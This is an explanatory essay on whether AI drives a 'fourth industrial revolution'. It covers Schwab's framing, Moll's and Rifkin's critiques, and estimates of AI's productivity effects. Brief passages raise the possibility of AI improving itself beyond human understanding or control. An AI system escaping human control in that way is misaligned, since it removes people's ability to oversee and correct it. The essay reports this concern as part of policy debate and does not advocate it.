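# Artificial intelligence as a fourth industrial revolution: promised benefits, existential risk and monitoring across borders

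## The claim that AI is bringing a new industrial revolution

The fourth industrial revolution is a name for a new economic era that, according to its proponents, follows the eras of steam, electricity and computing. In this era, artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies join the physical, digital and biological worlds. The name became popular in 2016. Politicians and scholars who discuss the idea often also say that AI is moving fast enough to endanger humanity and that countries will have to cooperate to monitor it.

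### Artificial intelligence today

Artificial intelligence is software that does things that people need intelligence to do. Many older AI programs followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, but most current systems rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. The leading method, deep learning, uses neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Training produces a model by running a huge number of examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish narrow AI, which does one task such as playing chess, from general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce images, write software and operate a computer. People in the field call the most capable general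 models of the day frontier models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for data, skilled staff and compute, the computing work of training and running AI. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a general-purpose model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion.

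Arguments about danger usually concern more advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers have not agreed on a test for either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for AGI. It took a well-educated adult as the standard, used a long-established psychological theory to split human cognition into ten abilities, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be, and why two people can disagree about how close the same system is to AGI.

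Others reject the standard itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it proves little about generality. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a financial standard, $100 billion in profit, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), for instance, concludes that the systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult test because they would have to pass on every ability and do not. A claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive by some year, means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

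### The usual list of four

Klaus Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. His book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2016) gave what has become the standard list of industrial revolutions. VDI nachrichten (2011), the newspaper of the Association of German Engineers, had already published a German version. The lists agree on the number of revolutions but agree less on their dates and technologies.

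| Revolution | Core technologies | Dates in Schwab | Dates in VDI nachrichten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Steam engine, railways, mechanical production | About 1760 to about 1840 | From the end of the 18th century |
| Second | Electricity, assembly line, mass production | Late 19th to early 20th century | From the turn of the 20th century |
| Third | Semiconductors, computers, automation | From the 1960s | From the mid-1970s |
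| Fourth | Schwab: mobile internet, cheap sensors, AI. VDI nachrichten: the internet of things | From the turn of the 21st century | The decade after 2011 |

*Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review of Schwab's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, repeats the list with almost the same dates but calls the book's tour of the subject "breathless".

Schwab and the German article place the internet differently. Schwab puts it in the third revolution, with mainframes and personal computers, and keeps only its mobile, ubiquitous form for the fourth, while the German article treats the internet as the driver of the fourth. The place of AI is even less settled. The German article mentions "intelligent software systems" but does not name AI as a driving technology, and Schwab describes AI as one driver alongside sensors and the mobile internet. The claim that AI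 is driving the fourth industrial revolution is therefore narrower than either original claim and needs its own evidence.

### From a German factory project to Davos

The German label began as the name of a research project. Wolfgang Wahlster, the founding director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), described its origin in DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021). In 2010 the research minister wanted ambitious projects that would turn German research into practical benefits for industry. Wahlster, Henning Kagermann of the engineering academy acatech and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry had one about "cyber-physical production systems", meaning factory equipment closely linked by sensors and software to a digital model of itself. At a meeting that December they agreed the name was too unwieldy. Wahlster suggested "Industrie 4.0", which evokes both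 a fourth industrial revolution and a software version number.

In a conventional automated factory, a central system controls each machine. Under Industrie 4.0, an unfinished part carries a digital memory with instructions for its own processing, which each machine reads when the part arrives. Built-in sensors trigger a correction when something goes wrong. The three men hoped this would keep manufacturing competitive in a high-wage country.

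Their article came out on 1 April 2011. Two days later Wahlster used the term in a speech at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, in front of Chancellor Angela Merkel and about 3,000 executives, and Merkel used it in her own remarks. For a strategy meeting in June, Wahlster had a DFKI designer draw the four stages of the industrial revolution in one graphic. The drawing was made to promote a research programme, but versions of it now appear in textbooks, where many students see it as economic history. According to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*, a working group presented provisional recommendations to two state secretaries in October 2012, before a presentation to the federal government at the next Hannover fair. Wahlster, who is not a neutral source, counts more than 100,000 publications on the subject in the first ten years.

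Schwab (2015) extended the idea beyond manufacturing in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of 12 December that described humanity as "on the brink" of a technological revolution. His book of the same title followed in January 2016, and the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting that month took "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as its theme. The Forum used the label again for its 2016 meeting in China, and in October it announced a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. Other writers had used the phrase before Schwab, with much less success.

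In the book, Schwab mentions Industrie 4.0 and explains that his own subject is much wider. It includes gene sequencing, nanotechnology, renewable energy and quantum computing, and he considers it new because these fields are fusing. He also says in the book that the revolution began at the turn of the century, whereas in the December article it was still just ahead.

### Schwab's case for a separate revolution

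Schwab knew that some academics regarded these developments as part of the third revolution. He disagreed because of their velocity, scope and systems impact.

Schwab uses "velocity" to mean that earlier revolutions moved at a linear pace and this one is exponential, because new technology helps to produce newer and more capable technology. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 200 after ten years if it gains 10 a year, but about 259 if it grows by 10% a year, and the gap keeps widening. Schwab compares the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, with the internet, which spread across the globe in less than a decade.

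The internet's quick spread cannot show that a fourth revolution is faster, because Schwab's own list places the internet in the third. Just before the comparison, he also notes that about 4 billion people, more than half of the world's population, lacked internet access. Two inventions are also too few to show whether the pace of change is increasing exponentially or just increasing.

Scope, which Schwab calls "breadth and depth" in the book, means that many technologies combine and change the economy, business, society and individuals together. Systems impact means that whole countries, companies and industries change, rather than single products or trades. Schwab compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. The Detroit companies had revenues of $250 billion, 1.2 million employees and a market value of $36 billion. The Silicon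 Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion, 137,000 employees, about a ninth as many, and a market value of $1.09 trillion. The comparison is only indirect evidence that entire systems have changed, since old industrial firms and technology firms do different work.

Schwab also divides the three reasons inconsistently. In the book, the change in "who" people are falls under breadth and depth. In the World Economic Forum's *An interview with Professor Klaus Schwab*, which dealt with the 2016 meeting in China, he put the change in what it means to be human under "impact". None of the three reasons has a threshold that would separate a revolution from a couple of decades of rapid change. They describe why the period felt different to Schwab, and a sceptic could accept all three descriptions and still hold that there have been only three industrial revolutions.

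### Promise, peril and framing

Schwab was both hopeful and alarmed from the start. "There has never been a time of greater promise or potential peril," he wrote, and elsewhere in the book he expects great benefits and big challenges "in equal measure", though he measures neither. *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the World Economic Forum's press release for the book, is similarly balanced. The hoped-for benefits are digital connections for billions more people, more efficient organisations and repairs to the natural environment. The worries are that organisations will fail to adapt, governments will fail to regulate, shifts in power will cause new security problems, inequality will grow and societies will fragment.

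These are serious worries, but none is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Schwab comes closer when he quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". He then moves on immediately to the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which he treats as good news. So the peril in the best-known book on the fourth industrial revolution is mostly social and economic, and readers who take it to mean extinction are adding to what the book says.

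Schwab openly wanted to influence how people saw the change. He complained that the world lacked a "consistent, positive and common narrative", which he thought essential for avoiding a popular backlash. He was asking for a particular framing. Framing is the choice of what to stress and what to compare something with, and it influences how readers judge it. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in real software. A software company could present this as an opportunity to fix most flaws before criminals find them, while a police force could present it as a threat because criminals could use the same agent. Both descriptions fit the result, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools.

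The term "industrial revolution" also shapes how readers see AI. It compares AI with steam and electricity, which most readers probably associate with higher living standards in the end, and so makes disruption look like a necessary part of progress. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons gives readers very different expectations, but neither comparison is evidence about AI.

Ten years after Schwab's book, claims about AI's promise still come with warnings about its dangers, and usually with an appeal to other countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham does not mention the steam engine, but he likewise speaks of AI's enormous potential to improve lives and warns that frontier models are advancing much faster than anyone expected. His fear is more specific than Schwab's. He worries that AI could improve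 itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people may be unable to understand or control. He calls for urgent international agreement on guardrails, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage the risks.

### Three claims in one

The pattern bundles together three claims that are easier to judge apart:

1. AI is driving an industrial revolution.
2. The speed of AI's progress could make it an existential risk.
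3. The hardest work will be carrying out and monitoring AI projects worldwide.

Velarde (2020) makes all three claims, with some hedging, in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a review first published in a journal in November 2019.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. AI could come to matter as much as electricity did without threatening anyone's survival. It could also be dangerous without transforming the economy, for example if a system that few businesses use helped someone build a biological weapon. The third claim is that monitoring, the regular gathering of information about what AI projects do, is the hardest problem. Anyone who makes this claim has to show that monitoring is harder than, for example, the technical problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend.

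## What counts as an industrial revolution, and whether this is the fourth

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was already 75 years old when Schwab made it famous. A Slate article published the week after the 2016 Davos meeting traced it to Albert Carr, who applied it to modern communications in 1940. Carr warned Americans that their democracy was at risk and proposed a technological revolution as the way forward. A writer in 1948 applied the phrase to atomic energy and supersonic flight, and another in 1955 applied it to electronics. In the 1970s it referred to computers, with atomic energy expected to follow, and according to a 1984 text, the economic historian Walt Rostow used it for information technology.

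A feeling of living through the fourth industrial revolution is poor evidence of one, since people had the same feeling about supersonic aircraft. Schwab could still be right. Writers in the 1970s and 1980s were right that computers would change the economy, though they may have miscounted, since most lists now count computers as the third revolution. Judging the latest claim requires a test that doesn't depend on how new the technology feels.

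### Moll's five criteria

The most detailed test comes from Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. In *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Moll (2022) identifies five kinds of change that took place between 1760 and 1850, during the first industrial revolution, which historians treat as the model for the others. He requires all five for any later period to count as an industrial revolution. In his view, the second (1865 to 1914) and third (from 1969) meet this test, while the 2010s meet none of the five criteria.

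| Criterion | In the first industrial revolution | Moll's finding for the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Technological revolution | Steam-powered textile factories | Gradual development of older digital technology |
| Labour process (how people do the work) | Workers operate large machines | Computers go on automating factories and offices, and work becomes more isolated |
| Workplace relations | Factory owners profit from a new working class | Trade unions and middle-skill jobs go on declining |
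| Community and social relations | Poor people leave the land for factory towns | Cities stay divided by class and race |
| Global change | Slave-grown cotton and colonial power | Companies go on moving production to cheap labour |

Moll makes the same argument for each of the last four criteria, that a trend that began in the third revolution is continuing, so nothing new has started. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of employees in trade unions fell from 30% in 1985 to 16% in 2019. Middle-skill jobs fell from 42% of all jobs in 2000 to 32% in 2019. Moll sees both declines as signs that the third revolution is deepening.

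Moll (2023), in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, bases his case on technology on how far back the supposedly new technologies go. He listed every technology assigned to the fourth revolution in more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles, then traced the origins of the most popular ones. AI research and the first program that learned to play draughts both date from the 1950s. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961. The "internet of things" goes back at least to the early 1980s, when staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so they could check from their desks whether it had cold drinks.

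This argument would also rule out the earlier industrial revolutions. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, half a century before the usual start of the first, and electronic computers were running in the 1940s, well before Moll's own date for the third. Almost every important technology has a long ancestry, and the date that matters is when it becomes good enough and cheap enough to change how people work. Moll has stronger evidence on that question. He went through the examples in Schwab's book and found things like a shirt that measures the wearer's breathing and sensors that monitor the flow in water pipes, which are useful but hardly a break with the digital age.

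Moll's verdict also came early by his own standard. He insists that historians judge revolutions over long periods, and he notes that writing about the social effects of the first one began to appear only after the 1830s, some 70 years after it started. By that standard, someone writing in 2022 about a revolution that supposedly began around 2000 could say that it was not yet visible, but Moll makes the stronger claim that the idea is "nonsense".

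### Objections from Rifkin and Morgan

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and work, had objected before the Davos meeting opened. In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, he agreed with most of what Schwab said about digital technology but not that it amounted to a fourth revolution. He argued that digital technology had shown the velocity, scope and systems impact Schwab described for decades. Computer chips had been doubling in capacity and halving in cost, and the internet had already upended music, television and news. He also saw nothing new in the blurring of physical, digital and biological worlds, because digitalisation inherently blurs them by turning sounds, images and even genes into information that computers can combine.

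Rifkin says an industrial revolution happens when new forms of communication, energy and transport come together. The first had the telegraph, coal and railways, and the second had the telephone, oil and motor vehicles. The third, which is still under construction, has the internet, renewable energy and, soon, driverless transport. On this definition, AI could not be a revolution by itself, however capable it became, because it is not a source of energy or a means of transport. That seems too strict. Rifkin also had a stake in the numbering, having written a book called *The Third Industrial Revolution*. He did allow that a technology as powerful and far-reaching as digitalisation might one day deserve the label "fourth", which leaves open whether AI is such a technology.

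In *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* (2019), Jamie Morgan, an economist at Leeds Beckett University, found that consultancies, think tanks and economic modellers dominated the literature on the fourth industrial revolution, with the World Economic Forum, McKinsey and Deloitte among the most prominent. Their forecasts of how many jobs machines could take over, often by about 2030, make the idea seem authoritative. Few of these writers say outright that technology determines the future, but they leave readers with the impression that the future is already set and they must adapt to it. Morgan calls this "quasi-determinism", and he thinks it leaves workers to prepare themselves and makes wider preparation by society seem less urgent.

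In one of Morgan's examples, Deloitte reported that British employment grew by 3 million between 2001 and 2016 but fell in 160 of 366 occupations. Deloitte took the falls as a sign that machines would eventually displace people, but someone else could have emphasized the overall growth. Morgan's critique is a good reason to check such forecasts carefully, though it can't show that they are wrong, because a firm that sells advice about disruption may still be right that disruption is coming.

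### The case for a separate revolution

Two South African defenders of the idea answered Moll in the same journal. Ntlatlapa (2023), in *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, complained that Moll had examined technologies one at a time, when Schwab's claim was about their fusion, as in artificial organs. Moll's answer was that the first revolution also fused technologies, including the cotton gin, the spinning mule, the mechanical loom and the steam engine, so fusion can't be what sets the fourth apart.

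In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived*, Marwala (2023) conceded that much of the technology had evolved from the third revolution, but called the fourth an "intelligence revolution" because he expected machines to become more intelligent than people. He also counted the popularity of the idea and governments' national plans for it as signs that the revolution was real. This is a weak argument, since governments also had plenty of plans for atomic energy in 1948.

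In a rejoinder, *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology?* (2023), Moll usefully distinguished a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution, which has to spread through society. A bionic hand can be revolutionary within its field of research without causing a technological revolution. He also thought Marwala's expectation was probably wrong, since even sophisticated computers seemed to lack common sense. This argument has held up poorly since Moll's main paper came out, eight months before ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) familiar to the public. Such systems now answer many everyday questions that once seemed to need common sense.

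The best reply to Moll is Kishtainy's (2025) *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published later in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Kishtainy argues that each industrial revolution had a new general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. These technologies were steam, electricity and computing. Each revolution also brought a new method of invention, which in the first was a way to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology distinct from computing, and also a new method of invention because it offers new ways to come up with ideas.

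This is better than Schwab's argument because it identifies AI's ability to help produce ideas, which earlier digital technology mostly lacked; the internet, for example, moves ideas around. Kishtainy says only that we "may well" be living through a fourth revolution. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes more confidently that AI already has all three marks of a general-purpose technology, but it supports this with a list of fields, from medicine to finance, rather than with measurements.

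### Moll's criteria applied to AI in 2026

Moll's verdict on technology no longer holds. Moll could fairly say in 2022 that Schwab's smart shirts were ordinary digital products, but general-purpose AI is much harder to dismiss in that way. For the reasons given above, AI's roots in the 1950s don't settle whether it is just another digital product.

The labour process has begun to change, at least for people who work at a screen. A programmer can now describe what a program should do, have an AI agent write it and then check the result, a change similar to the move from hand spinning to minding a machine. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes a general shift in which AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs and people do more of the judging and overseeing. But much of the economy is physical. Kishtainy points out that to take over completely, AI would have to learn to poach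 eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Moll's verdict is therefore out of date for some office work, but it still holds for much other work.

His "no" on workplace relations holds for now. The factory created new classes of owners and wage earners, whereas AI has mostly arrived inside existing companies, whose staff have the same employers and much the same contracts as before. Companies in which AI agents did nearly all the work and a few owners took nearly all the income would have different workplace relations, but they are not yet a normal way to organise production.

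His verdict on community life also holds, although it is the hardest to check. People have adopted general-purpose AI quickly, but that does not mean they live differently. The first industrial revolution moved people off the land and into crowded towns where cholera spread, and AI has not changed community life on that scale.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI marks a break in global change, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions each began in one sector and a few regions, while AI has spread through nearly all industries and across the world from the start. But Moll's criterion is about power between countries, which quick adoption can leave unchanged. Leading AI systems are so expensive to develop that poorer countries will mostly have to buy or borrow them. That looks more like the inequality Moll already saw in the third revolution than a new world order.

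By Moll's rule, 2026 does not qualify as a fourth industrial revolution, though it comes closer than 2022 did. The rule is open to question because Moll took his criteria from a revolution in manufacturing, and a revolution in mental work might not require people to move to factory towns.

### How slow the first revolution looked

Sceptics can also point out that AI has so far added only modestly to productivity, although the same was true of the first industrial revolution for decades.

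*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's 1985 estimates that British national product per person grew by 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760, before the revolution, and by 0.35% a year between 1780 and 1801, when it was supposedly well under way. At the second rate, output per person takes about 200 years to double. Growth in total output rose from 0.69% to 1.32% a year, but faster population growth offset nearly all of the increase. Later estimates put growth per person at about 0.48% a year over the whole period from 1700 to 1870, with faster growth between 1780 and 1801 and after 1830.

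Productivity in England followed a similar pattern. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that it grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. This increase came about half a century after the revolution's usual starting date, and even the faster rate was only about 0.5% a year.

Kishtainy, drawing on Crafts, explains why steam made little difference until after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If productivity rose by 10% a year in industries that made up 3% of the economy and stayed flat everywhere else, productivity across the whole economy would rise by only 0.3% a year, even though people in those industries would feel that everything was changing. Factory owners also had to bring workers together and reorganise production before they got the full benefit of the engines.

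Weak productivity figures therefore can't rule out an AI revolution, but they can't support one either, because an unimportant technology would produce the same figures. The estimates also count against using speed as a criterion, since a test that required fast growth from the outset would exclude the original Industrial Revolution. Moll quotes the historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote in 1922 that people call it a revolution because the change was fundamental, not because it was quick.

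### Other ways of counting

Not everyone who counts such revolutions makes AI the fourth. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis counts three, of mechanical power, computer power and brain power, with AI as the third. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee count two machine ages. Machines took over muscle work in the first and are taking over mental work in the second, which includes both computers and AI. Rifkin and Moll treat AI as a later stage of one long digital revolution. *Closer to Language than Steam* describes AI as driving a "cognitive revolution" that follows the agricultural and industrial ones.

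Moll summarises a longer list by the economist Carlota Perez, who counts five technological revolutions, starting in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. The last is the age of information and telecommunications. Another writer has added a sixth that includes AI. Moll objects that such lists treat a change in technology as a change in the whole of society.

These writers largely agree that steam, electricity and computers mattered, but they count different numbers of industrial revolutions because they use different criteria. Makridakis sorts by the kind of power that machines supply, which puts AI in an era of its own. Rifkin sorts by infrastructure and doesn't give AI a separate era. These counts don't show how capable or dangerous AI will become.

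The choice affects which precedent people use. If AI is a late stage of computing, much of what it needs is already in place, including the internet, the devices and several decades of practice, so its economic effects could arrive fairly soon. If it is a new general-purpose technology like steam, companies may have to reorganise first, and the largest gains could be decades away. Kishtainy expects gains that come faster than steam's but fall short of what some enthusiasts project.

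The question also matters for policy, because a government that believes a new era is about to begin may focus on preparing for it through training schemes and national strategies. Moll worries that this draws attention away from people the digital economy has already left behind, such as garment workers in Ethiopia who sew for international brands at some of the lowest wages in the world.

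## How much economic change would make AI the driving technology

Kishtainy's three marks of a general-purpose technology (wide use, steady improvement and further inventions) go back to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in 1995. The electric motor, for example, made further inventions such as the washing machine possible.

AI keeps improving, as OpenAI's rising scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test showed. It has also begun to prompt inventions in other fields. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) give the examples of AlphaFold, which helps biologists work out the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. They add that laboratories still have to test those materials, of which there are millions.

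Wide use is the hardest mark to judge. General-purpose AI already has a vast number of users, but most businesses could probably get by for a while without it, whereas a factory in 1950 could not run without electricity. Some economists require only that a technology "eventually" comes into wide use, and by that standard AI is already a good candidate. But none of the three marks specifies an amount of economic change, so even if AI meets them all, we can infer little about how much the economy will change.

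### As big as electricity, or as big as the industrial revolution

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) sort technologies into three levels by how much change they cause. All three require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources.

| Level | Change required | Past example |
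|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one field, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life, usually with higher productivity across the economy | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | All of that, and a radical change in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

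Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is still the usual meaning, but it matches the third level in the table, not the second, so the labels can mislead.

Schwab's second revolution had electricity as a core technology, so to drive a fourth one, AI would only have to reach the middle level, like electricity. It could do that without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The claim requires much less change than the whole move from farms to factories, which is what some people think of when they hear "industrial revolution".

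Aghion and Bunel's figures give a rough idea of the size of the middle level. European labour productivity (output per hour or per worker) grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electricity. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. These are increases of 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, so a technology that raised annual growth by about one point for a decade would be in the same class as the earlier drivers. This yardstick is crude, because it credits the whole increase to one technology, and in both cases growth fell back afterwards.

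### Why electricity took thirty years

Electricity's gains arrived about thirty years after the technology did. Early factories had one central shaft that drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Owners who bought a dynamo kept this layout at first and gained little from the change. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run on its own power. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

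Computers had a similar delay. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American growth did not pick up until nine years later.

Aghion and Bunel apply the thirty-year lag to AI and conclude that its effect should appear within a few years of 2024. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground over hand-written rules. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the early 2050s. The comparison with electricity is a good reason to expect some delay, but it can't be used to predict when the gains will arrive.

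### Acemoglu's sum

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

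Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the economy. He assumes that using AI will be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Studies of workers suggest that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is just over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year, which is less than a tenth of what computers added.

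Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 22.8% (40% of labour costs, times labour's 57% share) |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

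Their result, 0.68 points a year, is ten times as large and not far below the gain from computers. The first input matters most because it triples, from 19.9% in a study that looked at tasks one by one to 60% in a study of the abilities that jobs require. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses another definition, counting a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

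Acemoglu's second input looks like his weakest. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and it describes how much was worth automating at the prices of the time. Using it for the next ten years assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel reach 50% by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. If costs fell by half each year, the figure would be about 80%. The third input differs because Aghion and Bunel include a study of programmers that Acemoglu excluded because he considered the task it tested too narrow.

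Aghion and Bunel estimate between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, using the most cautious and most generous inputs they consider reasonable. Published forecasts vary about as much, with Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) reporting predictions for labour productivity from 0.1 to about 1 point a year. The formula's arithmetic is sound, but it can't settle whether AI is comparable to electricity, because its result depends almost entirely on inputs that nobody knows well. The 19.9% figure dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much, so it is probably too low now.

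Both versions count savings on tasks that people already do, but not new products or faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the omission in their own estimate. They argue that using AI to produce goods gives a gain that stops once every firm has adopted it, whereas using AI to produce ideas could raise growth permanently, by an amount they do not try to estimate.

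### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a shortage of workers normally holds growth back, because people can turn output into more machines but not into more workers. If AI could do everything that workers do, investment could buy more of it. The extra AI workers would raise output, which would pay for still more of them. Their paper gives three versions of this argument.

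Suppose that, without new ideas, doubling all workers and machines multiplies output by 2^β. If a country could copy every factory with its staff, β would be 1 and output would double. But some of the new workers would do research, and a new idea can help everyone at once. Evidence from the American economy suggests that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by about 2^0.32, or 1.25, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling everything would therefore multiply output by 2^(β + 0.32), which is about 2.5 when β is 1. If β is above 0.68, the exponent is greater than 1, so each round of investment produces a more than proportional return and growth keeps accelerating.

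The second version assumes no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu take a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations a second. At 2023 prices, enough computing to match one worker would then cost about $15,000, and the economy could pass 30% growth if people saved around 20% of output, as Western countries have done at times. But if the brain does ten times as many operations, the price rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely, at least until computing gets cheaper. The price also leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work such as bricklaying.

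The third version allows for tasks that AI never learns to do. If AI takes over 90% of tasks very cheaply, people and machines can all move to the remaining 10%. If tasks can substitute for one another moderately well, output becomes 100 times as large. That is growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, or 26%, which is below the threshold, if spread over twenty. If 25% of tasks cannot be automated and tasks substitute poorly for one another, output becomes only eight times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of the three arguments, partly because it assumes that AI's output on automated tasks is unlimited. By their estimate, all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

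They then go through the objections:

- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think the profits would be too tempting for restrictions to last everywhere. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards and Parliament gave up in the 1840s.
- Land or energy might run out. But the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities cover only 1.5% of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold, though not for ever.
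- Automation might be slow, with robotics as the likeliest holdout. They put the longest plausible delay at 30 to 40 years, and they expect the last tasks to bring the largest gains because each removes a remaining bottleneck.
- AI systems might be too unreliable to work without supervision, in which case the tasks that need a human supervisor act as a bottleneck.

They rate each of these as unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only "about even". That caution seems right because the models, though they fit economic history fairly well, have never been tested on an economy in which investment can add workers.

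### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes powerful AI seriously but expects growth to speed up slowly. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls such tasks weak links. They limit total output, just as a restaurant with unlimited cooked food can serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry.

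Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested the idea on American data. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines, and little from using better machines for the same tasks. If the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

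They then simulated future growth. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, annual growth rises from the roughly 2% of the past 150 years to only 2.5% by 2075. In their extreme case, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest. Growth explodes in that case, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

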